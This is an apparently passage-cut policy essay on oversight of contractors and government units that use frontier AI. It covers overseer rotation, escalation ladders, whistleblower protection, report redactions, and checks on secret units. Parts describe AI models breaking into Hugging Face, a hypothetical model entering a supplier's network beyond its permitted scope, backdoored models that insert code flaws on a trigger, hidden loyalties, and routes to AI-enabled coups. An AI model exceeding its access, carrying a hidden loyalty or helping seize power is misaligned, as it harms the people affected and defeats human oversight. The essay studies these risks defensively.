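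If all the state examiners shared this leniency, comparing them with one another would not have revealed it. But when supervisors take turns, a bank also has a reason to wait for the more lenient one. If two inspectorates took turns at Larkfield, a serious finding by either should stay open until both agreed that Larkfield had fixed the problem.

Rotating the overseers of AI contractors requires at least two inspectorates, which are hard to find. Leicht calls METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and investigator, and says Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, is "getting there". He argues that the government should not have to rely on one organisation, and mentions rotating evaluators as a partial remedy for social capture. Charnock and colleagues also favour using several organisations where necessary, though mainly to bring in enough expertise.

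Having one inspectorate supply the overseer and the other spend a week at Larkfield each year is more practical than swapping the whole team annually, which would lose most of what each inspectorate had learned there. The visiting inspectorate would choose its own files before reading the overseer's reports. The two should have different funders, though they would still share some blind spots because many AI evaluators trained together and read the same research.

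### Moving the leader

Evidence about local ties supports the old Chinese rule. In India, chance partly determines whether elite civil servants are assigned to their home states. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2018) used this to compare officers posted at home with those posted elsewhere. People who dealt with the officers rated those at home as more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure. Yet officers at home were more likely to be promoted late in their careers, apparently because new chief ministers favoured officers from their own home districts.

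The ratings were opinions, and some respondents may have assumed that local officials help their friends. Still, near-random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most. An inspectorate should ask candidates about friends, former housemates and research collaborators at a contractor, as well as past employers. It can exclude the founder's old friends, even though the field may be too small to exclude everyone with a connection.

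A developer can rotate team leaders only where it appoints them. It can move the head of a subsidiary or an internal unit every three or four years, and choose a successor who did not help to build the team. The new head will want to know which problems are the predecessor's fault, and so has a reason to look for them. But some teams depend on their leader's technical skill, and a leader who expects to move may neglect work that will take five years to produce results.

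Larkfield's founder owns the firm, so nobody can rotate them out of the role. The developer can borrow a milder rule from banking. American regulators advise banks to make staff in sensitive positions take two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds need daily attention from the person running them. Larkfield's contract could require the founder to take the same leave. During the leave, their login would be suspended and someone else would run every job. The overseer would then look for clients who refuse to deal with anyone else, or payments that nobody can explain. A founder with a loyal deputy could still run a scheme by telephone, but they would have to trust the deputy to keep it secret.

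### What rotation costs

Rotation loses knowledge, because a new overseer does not know which alerts are routine or which engineers will answer candidly. Charnock and colleagues note that familiarity with a developer's systems speeds up the response to an incident. Rotation can also cause practical problems. U4 reports that when El Salvador rotated its customs staff without enough planning, some of them lacked the access they needed and goods piled up in long delays.

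New overseers also depend on the host to teach them, and they absorb its excuses most easily while they are learning. If learning takes six months, it fills half of a one-year posting, a quarter of a two-year posting and a tenth of a five-year posting. Frequent rotation can therefore increase the risk of capture through this dependence, even as it closes another route to capture.

Someone at the contractor may also specialise in winning over newcomers. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar (2013) in which rotation makes it not worthwhile for each client to befriend every new official. A middleman who stays in place can befriend them instead and sell the connection to many clients, so corruption may increase. At Larkfield, the middleman could be a friendly office manager who finds each new overseer a flat and shows them how things work. The inspectorate should arrange housing, logins and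 the first month's training itself.

A leader can also wait for a troublesome overseer to leave. If the overseer asks a difficult question in month 22 of a 24-month posting, the leader may promise a full answer in month 25. Every finding should therefore keep its original deadline when it passes to the successor. The departing overseer should also be available by telephone for a few months, so that the leader cannot falsely claim that the overseer had agreed to something.

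Managers can use transfers as a punishment. U4 cites a study of the Turkish national police in which most respondents said managers often applied the rotation policy unfairly. One officer admitted getting a false medical report to avoid a move he thought was political. Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism. In Benin, customs officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the money.

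An inspectorate under pressure from a developer could remove a troublesome overseer and call it routine rotation. To prevent this, the inspectorate should fix the end date before the posting begins and put any earlier move through the same procedure as a dismissal. Extensions need the same scrutiny, because a founder who pushes hard to keep an overseer may have a bad reason for liking them.

### How long a posting should last

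No AI evaluator has yet stayed at a company long enough to need rotating. Embedded assessments lasted days or weeks until METR's team joined Anthropic in October. A simple model can still show how the benefits and drawbacks of rotation interact, although all its numbers are guesses.

Suppose an overseer's competence starts at 0.5 and rises steadily to 1 over the first six months. Independence starts at 1 and declines continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year, so after *t* years it is e^(−0.1*t*). Effectiveness at any moment is competence multiplied by independence, so an overseer who entirely lacks either one is ineffective.

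The average over a posting of *T* years, for any *T* of at least six months, is

[(1 − e^(−0.1*T*)) / 0.1 − 0.123] / *T*

The first part is what a fully competent overseer would achieve over the whole posting, and 0.123 is the amount lost while the overseer is learning. For a one-year posting this gives 0.952 − 0.123, or about 0.83. Slower learning increases the loss.

| Length of posting | Learning takes six months | Learning takes one year | Learning takes two years |
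|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 years | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 3 years | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 7 years | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The best posting lasts about 20 months if learning takes six months, nearly two and a half years if it takes a year, and almost three and a half years if it takes two. Faster capture shortens the best posting, to about 14 months if independence falls by 20 percent a year and learning takes six months.

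The difference between 0.83 and 0.84 is far too small to matter when the inputs are guesses. Two years is a better choice than one for Larkfield because it halves the number of handovers. The model better supports the claim that five or seven years is too long, unless overseers lose their independence much more slowly than in the model. They may do so in nuclear power. If learning took two years and independence fell by only 2 percent a year, the best posting would last a little over seven years, close to the NRC's old limit.

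How long an overseer should stay also depends on the kind of danger. Multiplying by independence makes sense when the danger is deliberate harm by the founder, since a captured overseer will look away. It is too harsh when the danger is carelessness, because an overseer who likes the founder will still point out an open internet connection, and the founder will be grateful. A contractor that could do little deliberate harm could therefore keep an overseer for four or five years.

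If a new overseer spends three months learning alongside the predecessor and takes over with a competence of 0.75, average competence rises to 0.92 for a one-year posting and 0.89 for a two-year one. But the inspectorate then pays two people for three months at each handover, which adds 25 percent to the salary cost of one-year postings and 12.5 percent to that of two-year ones. Two-year postings are again better value for money.

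The calculation assumes that the newcomer learns facts, not excuses, from the predecessor. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, inspectors had an innocent explanation for nearly every symptom of the corrosion. A newcomer who hears such explanations first may never question them. The newcomer should therefore spend the first few weeks of the overlap at the inspectorate, reading logs and listing whatever looks odd, before asking the predecessor about any of it.

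### A rota for six overseers

Suppose an inspectorate has six overseers and four contractors, including Larkfield. Four overseers are posted at any time and two are free. If all four postings began on the same day and lasted two years, the inspectorate would lose its knowledge of every contractor at once. The first postings should therefore last 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, and later ones two years. One overseer then hands over every six months, starting at the end of the first year. On the model's assumptions, each of the first postings scores at least 0.83.

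The inspectorate draws each successor by lot three months before the handover. Two candidates are too few for a useful draw, so a second inspectorate offers a third. If that person is chosen, one of the free overseers goes to the second inspectorate in exchange. The table shows one possible result, in which the inspectorate's own staff, A to F, are chosen in every draw.

| Month | Contractor | Overseer leaving | Own staff in the draw | Overseer arriving |
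|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four | None | None | A at Larkfield, B, C and D at the others |
| 12 | Larkfield | A | E, F | E |
| 18 | Second contractor | B | F, A | F |
| 24 | Third contractor | C | A, B | B |
| 30 | Fourth contractor | D | A, C | A |
| 36 | Larkfield | E | C, D | C |

Nobody should return to a contractor within four years of leaving. Overseer A, who left Larkfield in month 12, could go back in month 60 at the earliest. If this rule or a conflict of interest excludes a candidate, the inspectorate should borrow another rather than shorten the gap.

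The two free overseers together work about 440 days a year. Back-checks and surprise visits at four contractors take 100 of those days, the two overlaps about 110, and cover for the other overseers' holidays about 100. That leaves about 130 days for training, illness and unexpected investigations. Free overseers should not check the work of someone they are about to replace, because they might be reluctant to uncover a crisis they would then have to handle.

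At $300,000 each, the two extra people cost $600,000 a year. They save the $160,000 that the four contractors would otherwise pay for back-checks, so the rota adds about $110,000 a year to the cost of overseeing each contractor.

An inspectorate with only two or three overseers cannot run this rota. It could instead follow the rule for small audit firms and leave an overseer in place for longer, while another body reviews a sample of the work every year. It could also adopt the NRC's practice of sending inspectors elsewhere for a week. Larkfield's overseer would go to another contractor once or twice a year while a visitor works at Larkfield. The visitor should not read the overseer's notes before arriving.

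## Reporting a finding and getting it acted on

Rotation helps keep Larkfield's overseers honest, but their findings protect people only if someone with authority acts on them. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. Getting a reply from executives did not prevent the break-in. Overseers therefore need a deadline for action on each finding and someone else to take it to if nothing is done, and the people who receive it need a reason to act.

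### Audits and penalties in Brazil

Audits of Brazilian local governments offer good evidence on what gives people such a reason. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the reports and sent them to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared mayors audited before the 2004 election with mayors of equally corrupt places audited after it. Where auditors had found two corrupt practices, an audit before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station to spread the news.

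*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that the lottery had selected for a second audit with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the places that had been audited before. An earlier audit also made legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, about 20 percent more likely. The researchers estimated that most of the fall in corruption came from mayors' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

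The lottery makes the 8 percent figure fairly reliable, though some mayors may simply have learned what auditors look for. The explanation is less certain because it relies on an economic model of how mayors weigh risks. Larkfield's founder faces no voters, and few hospital managers would read a report about a testing firm. The founder will probably worry more about prosecution or losing the model than about bad publicity. The inspectorate cannot impose either penalty, so it has to get its findings to someone who can.

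### An escalation ladder

Escalation means taking an unresolved finding to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They don't specify what should trigger each step. A contractor team also needs an earlier step, which is reporting to the team's own leader. The triggers and deadlines below are a matter of judgement.

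| Who receives the finding | What sends it there | Deadline | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local leader | An honest mistake that has harmed nobody outside the team | Reply in one working day; repair, or a dated plan, in five | The finding goes to the responsible officer the next working day |
| Delegating body's responsible officer | A missed deadline, harm to an outsider, or any suspicion of the leader | Reply the same day; written decision in five working days | The finding goes to the board, and any pause in the team's work continues |
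| Board committee or trust | The officer rejects a serious finding, gives no decision or is involved | Written decision in five working days | The inspectorate goes to a public authority |
| Public authority | A suspected serious crime or a danger to life, immediately; otherwise, a serious finding that the board has not resolved | The authority sets its own; the inspectorate asks again after seven days | The inspectorate tries another authority, warns other developers and publishes a short notice |

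The responsible officer might be someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but should not also manage sales to Larkfield. At board level, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Someone at the inspectorate should track the deadlines, because a captured overseer could let them pass. A request for more time should count as silence unless the inspectorate agrees.

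The contract should name a post and a deputy at each step, since posts can disappear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the team was the third safety team OpenAI had dissolved. If both the post and deputy are vacant, the finding should move up a step.

A promise to repair a fault should not close the finding. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified that claim, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Larkfield's overseer should repeat the original test before closing a finding.

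The last step is the hardest to arrange because no American agency supervises AI contractors as such. The inspectorate should therefore decide in advance whom it would call, which might be the FBI for a break-in and the state attorney general for deceived clients. Charnock and colleagues suggest a tailored and largely unredacted report, with the agreement specifying beforehand what the evaluator must withhold. They warn that the prospect of such reports may discourage developers from voluntary assessments. A developer that writes the ladder into Larkfield's contract would also expose itself, because the upper steps apply to its own officer and board.

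### When to leave the local leader out

The overseer should go straight to the responsible officer if the leader might have ordered the misconduct, might profit from hiding it or could destroy the evidence, or if the finding would reveal which employee had talked. The overseer should do the same after being threatened, as a State Department investigator in Iraq reportedly was by a manager at the security company Blackwater in 2007. Because warning a guilty leader usually does more harm than offending an innocent one, the overseer should not need proof of the leader's involvement.

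The leader should not be able to tell when this happens. Larkfield's overseer should therefore send every finding to the inspectorate first, and the inspectorate should decide each afternoon which ones to forward to the founder. If the overseer normally took findings straight to the founder, a sudden silence might warn the founder and allow time to delete files.

Leaving the founder out can also be a mistake. There may be an innocent explanation, or a simple fault that an engineer could repair in an hour. The officer should secure the records, suspend access if necessary, and then let the founder answer in writing before imposing any lasting penalty.

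### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Many findings will start with something an employee says, so the ladder depends on staff feeling safe to talk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also helped investigate it. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

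Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research who had helped with the outside investigation. Korbak had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

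Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

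OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

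On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted answers by 13 November. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

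The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to trace a leak about a model's design, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish. But if a company does not clearly explain why it dismissed people, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them dismissed too. Justified dismissals could leave them just as afraid to talk to outsiders as unjustified ones.

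### What staff may tell an overseer

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Larkfield's staff need similar rules, preferably on one page signed by the founder, the developer and the inspectorate.

The page should state that staff may tell the overseer anything about Larkfield's use of the model, including clients' secrets, without asking permission or reporting the conversation afterwards. A short list of exceptions, such as passwords and legal advice, is easier to follow than a general duty to protect "sensitive information". Anthropic similarly tells its staff the few subjects, such as model architecture, that they may not discuss with METR.

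Staff also need to know which channels they may use, such as private meetings, the overseer's telephone and an encrypted message service run by the inspectorate. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They help if someone steals a phone, but they leave an innocent employee unable to prove what the messages said. The inspectorate should therefore keep a sealed copy of every message, so an independent lawyer can check an accusation of leaking without showing the messages to the founder. Larkfield should have no right to search phones for contacts with the inspectorate.

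Every employee meets the overseer twice a year, so any dismissal could be retaliation for what the employee said there. Larkfield should give the inspectorate written reasons for each dismissal. The inspectorate could not block a dismissal, but if it found the reasons unconvincing, it could report that to the responsible officer as a finding against the founder.

People will also want to know what happens to their information. Under the November agreement, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The rule may prevent evaluators from publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely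 to embarrass it. Larkfield's overseer should use conversations as leads and look for records that show the same thing, which also helps to hide who talked.

### Whether whistleblower laws cover contractors' staff

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the government or to their own management. An overseer from a private inspectorate is neither.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Would it protect an engineer at Larkfield? |
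|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to certain people at their employer | Yes, in California, but probably not for talking only to a private overseer |
| US laws on federal contractors | Contractors' and subcontractors' staff who report serious wrongdoing or danger connected with a federal contract | Only on federal work |
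| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | People who give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking | From a trade-secret claim, but not from dismissal |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors' and suppliers' staff, who report breaches of EU law in listed fields | Yes, in the EU, though firms with fewer than 50 workers generally need no internal channel |

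An engineer who talks only to the overseer may therefore have no legal protection, so the contract has to provide it. It should forbid retaliation, let staff enforce that ban themselves, and allow the developer to suspend Larkfield's access if the founder retaliates. The inspectorate should also pay for a lawyer who can help staff report to an official, since those reports may be legally protected. If California extends its protection to contractors, as officials recommended in November, the new law should also cover reports to licensed private verifiers.

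Charnock and colleagues would also protect evaluators from retaliation by their own employer if they go to the authorities. Without this protection, an inspectorate that depends on a few developers might punish an overseer for going to the police.

### Who decides what readers see

Public reports have to leave some things out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. But Reuters reports that trade secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions.

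The terms for publishing findings have varied widely in 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, and METR disclosed this at the top. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's redaction terms are better because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

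The evaluator should decide the final wording. The host could have ten working days to correct errors and request redactions, after which silence would count as consent. The host could also publish a reply. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it released its own 38-page technical report alongside METR's 91-page one, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Within the inspectorate, an overseer who disagrees with an editor's changes should be able to attach a dissent.

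Acceptable redactions would cover unrepaired weaknesses, personal data, legal advice and genuine trade secrets. The report should label each redaction with its category and state whether it affects a conclusion. If the evaluator thinks a redaction is unjustified, the label should include the word "disputed", which reveals nothing about the hidden text. A lawyer both sides chose in advance could then read the original and rule on the redaction within a week.

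An exit clause, which lets the host block publication, can make the published reports misleading as a group. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find something serious in 30. Developers block 20 of those 30 reports, along with 5 of the other 70 to protect trade secrets. Readers see 75 reports, of which 10, or 13 percent, contain a serious finding. They may conclude that serious problems are less than half as common as they are.

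Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would still require disclosure of each assessment's purpose and dates. In this example, readers would then know that 25 reports had been blocked. They could reasonably suspect that any one of them contained a serious finding, since 20 of the 25 did. A developer whose report contained no serious finding would therefore have a reason to allow publication.

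### One finding at Larkfield, day by day

Suppose an engineer mentions in a routine interview that the model got into a medical supplier's computer three weeks ago. Larkfield had permission to attack a hospital's network, but that network had an open link to the supplier's. The gateway detected only traffic to the hospital and blocked nothing. The founder told the team to keep quiet because the hospital's contract was up for renewal.

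| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The overseer tells the inspectorate but not the founder. The inspectorate calls the developer's responsible officer the same afternoon. |
| 2 | The developer secures its transcripts and the stored copies of Larkfield's logs. The overseer reads every session from the hospital job and finds the one that reached the supplier. |
| 3 | The officer suspends the founder's login and calls the hospital and the supplier. The overseer then sends the founder written questions. |
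| 5 | The founder replies that the accident was trivial and that a report would have followed after the renewal. |
| 8 | The officer's deadline arrives. The officer wants another two weeks to avoid upsetting a good customer, and the inspectorate refuses. |
| 9 | The inspectorate sends the file to the board committee, which has until day 16. |
| 15 | The committee bars the founder from starting sessions for six months. It also orders Larkfield to disclose every accident from the past year to the clients affected. |
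| 45 | The overseer has an engineer rerun the job on a test network with a similar link, and confirms that the model now stops at the boundary. |
| 105 | The inspectorate publishes a short account without naming the hospital or the supplier. |

The overseer reads all the sessions from the job so that the search does not point to one engineer. The supplier learns of the finding on day 3 because it may need to change passwords and should not have to wait for the developer to decide on a penalty. By day 3, the founder can no longer destroy the main evidence. If the transcript had shown a deliberate attack, the inspectorate would have called the police on day 2. If the committee had missed its deadline, the inspectorate would have gone to the state attorney general on day 17.

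The committee could have ended Larkfield's access altogether. That would have deterred other founders, but the engineer who spoke up and 39 colleagues could have lost their jobs. Staff who expect every report to close the firm will stop talking to the overseer. The committee therefore reserves the harshest penalty for a second concealment or a deliberate attack.

The founder may still try to work out who talked, so for the next year the inspectorate checks Larkfield's pay rises and promotions as well as its dismissals.

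## Secret government work, where the delegating body may be the danger

The finding at Larkfield led to action because the developer had no part in the founder's cover-up and could cut off the model. But an overseer who depends on the delegating body can only check the team on that body's behalf, not the body itself. For example, if a defence secretary told a secret unit to use a model to read opposition politicians' messages, and the unit's overseer answered to the defence department as the delegating body, the overseer's report would go to the person who gave the order.

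Secrecy also leaves fewer people who could object. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may learn about the programme, and the department running it usually decides who they are. Anyone who objects may commit a crime by telling an outsider. AI shrinks the group further by doing work that once needed staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989, but a few officials with many AI agents could now read an enormous number of messages.

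### What the Pentagon's contracts disclose

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own models, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called a conflict of interest.

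An amendment of 27 February 2026 covers OpenAI's work on classified networks and provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

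OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated decisions. The public cannot tell who checks compliance. OpenAI's engineers might notice a violation, but their job is to make the system work for a customer their employer wants to keep.

Anthropic's experience shows how little leverage a developer may have over a government. The company refused to put its models on classified networks under a new contract unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services, until a federal judge overturned the decision in August. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike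 that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

By May the Pentagon had signed AI agreements with seven companies, but not with Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Having several suppliers reduces the damage from a hidden flaw in one company's model, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace if it objects to how the military uses its model.

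A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, may make suppliers even more cautious. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises controllable systems and clear accountability "under the Constitutional chain of command", which ends with the president. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A developer might reasonably wonder whether repeated complaints about misuse would count as such a pattern.

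### Who tests the government's models

In April the White House asked the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing unit, to resign just days into the job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally, but outsiders could no longer read the results.

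The order, signed on 2 June, gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides, through a classified process, which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be covered. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers take part voluntarily and the order does not let the government veto a release. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that in August the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

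The NSA has the expertise and clearances to test a secret system, but it belongs to the Defense Department, one of the main users of such systems. A test of how well a model can hack also would not reveal whom the government is using it against. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued before the order that reviewers from the intelligence agencies would be influenced by industry and would not be independent. Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes with their own stable funding. These institutes could test the commercial versions of models, but they would still need permission to enter a secret unit.

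### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the worst thing such a unit could do, which is to carry out a coup. Past coups needed many willing people, because soldiers had to seize buildings and officials had to obey the new rulers. In August 1991 the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader may no longer need their consent.

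The report describes three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could hide a loyalty inside systems that everybody else trusts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while its opponents had nothing comparable. If the AI also speeds up AI research, the group's lead could grow before outsiders know about it.

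The proposed checks would make it harder for one group to control everything. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, put the same limits into government contracts, and test the models for hidden loyalties. They would also share powerful capabilities with several institutions. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures would need their own technical experts.

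This argument is about future systems, and nobody has yet seized a country this way. A full takeover would probably require machines that can hold territory, or enough soldiers willing to follow the new leader. But a government could already use AI to spy on its opponents before an election. An overseer is more likely to face this kind of abuse than an armed takeover, and has a better chance of stopping it.

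### Secret loyalties

A hidden loyalty is hard to find even with good access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

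A trigger like the one in the first experiment is called a backdoor. A secret loyalty is broader, because the model advances somebody's interests whenever it can. For example, a model analysing intelligence might overlook evidence against a particular official.

The foundation is mainly concerned about who would look for this. The executive branch, which the president leads, has good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to check whether the model favours the president. Developers depend on the same branch for contracts, export licences and lenient antitrust enforcement, so they might adjust a model to please it even without an order.

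The foundation gives no example of a developer having done so. It also overstates its case when it claims that only executive-branch institutions can evaluate frontier models. METR and Britain's AISI evaluate them too, though neither is known to test the versions on the Pentagon's classified networks.

It proposes an evaluator inside GAO, the audit agency of Congress, or in a similar body. Developers might welcome this, because if they were pressured to plant a loyalty in a model, they could reply that somebody would probably find it. But the foundation also warns that an evaluator's access can be used to shape a model, and that risk applies to Congress too. GAO's staff should therefore be able to read and test the weights but not change them.

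### A single government project

The danger would be greatest if a government brought all its most advanced AI work into one secret project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would avoid such a project unless it were needed to reduce other risks.

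Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests ways to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Technical staff could start an emergency pause. A dissenting employee could remain anonymous by having someone else present the concern, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

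Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would help if scientists discovered a danger their leaders did not know about, but would be useless if the president had ordered the misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants contingency plans for an internal power grab, but would have a division of the project itself write them.

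A court decision has since made the board less secure. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for good cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give this protection to members of similar commissions that wield executive power. A board that controlled a government project might well count as such a commission.

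The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, and can require the Senate to approve new members. Suppose the project needed the votes of five of the board's seven members to train a model. If a president dismissed three of them, training would stop until the Senate approved at least one replacement. The president could still dismiss members, but doing so would be much less useful.

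### Speed, leaks and rival branches

Officials have good reason to resist outside overseers, because a unit defending a power grid from an attack cannot wait for a committee to meet. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve urgent wiretaps immediately and apply to a court within seven days. An AI unit could also act first, as long as it could not switch off the logs. But seven days would be far too long if the emergency were a pretext for a coup, so the overseers should learn of the action at once.

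Each additional overseer might also leak. If each of 25 people in a unit independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 percent. Adding five overseers would raise it to about 26 percent. These numbers are invented, and an overseer who knows about everything could do more damage by leaking than a clerk could. But the comparison suggests having a few overseers rather than none.

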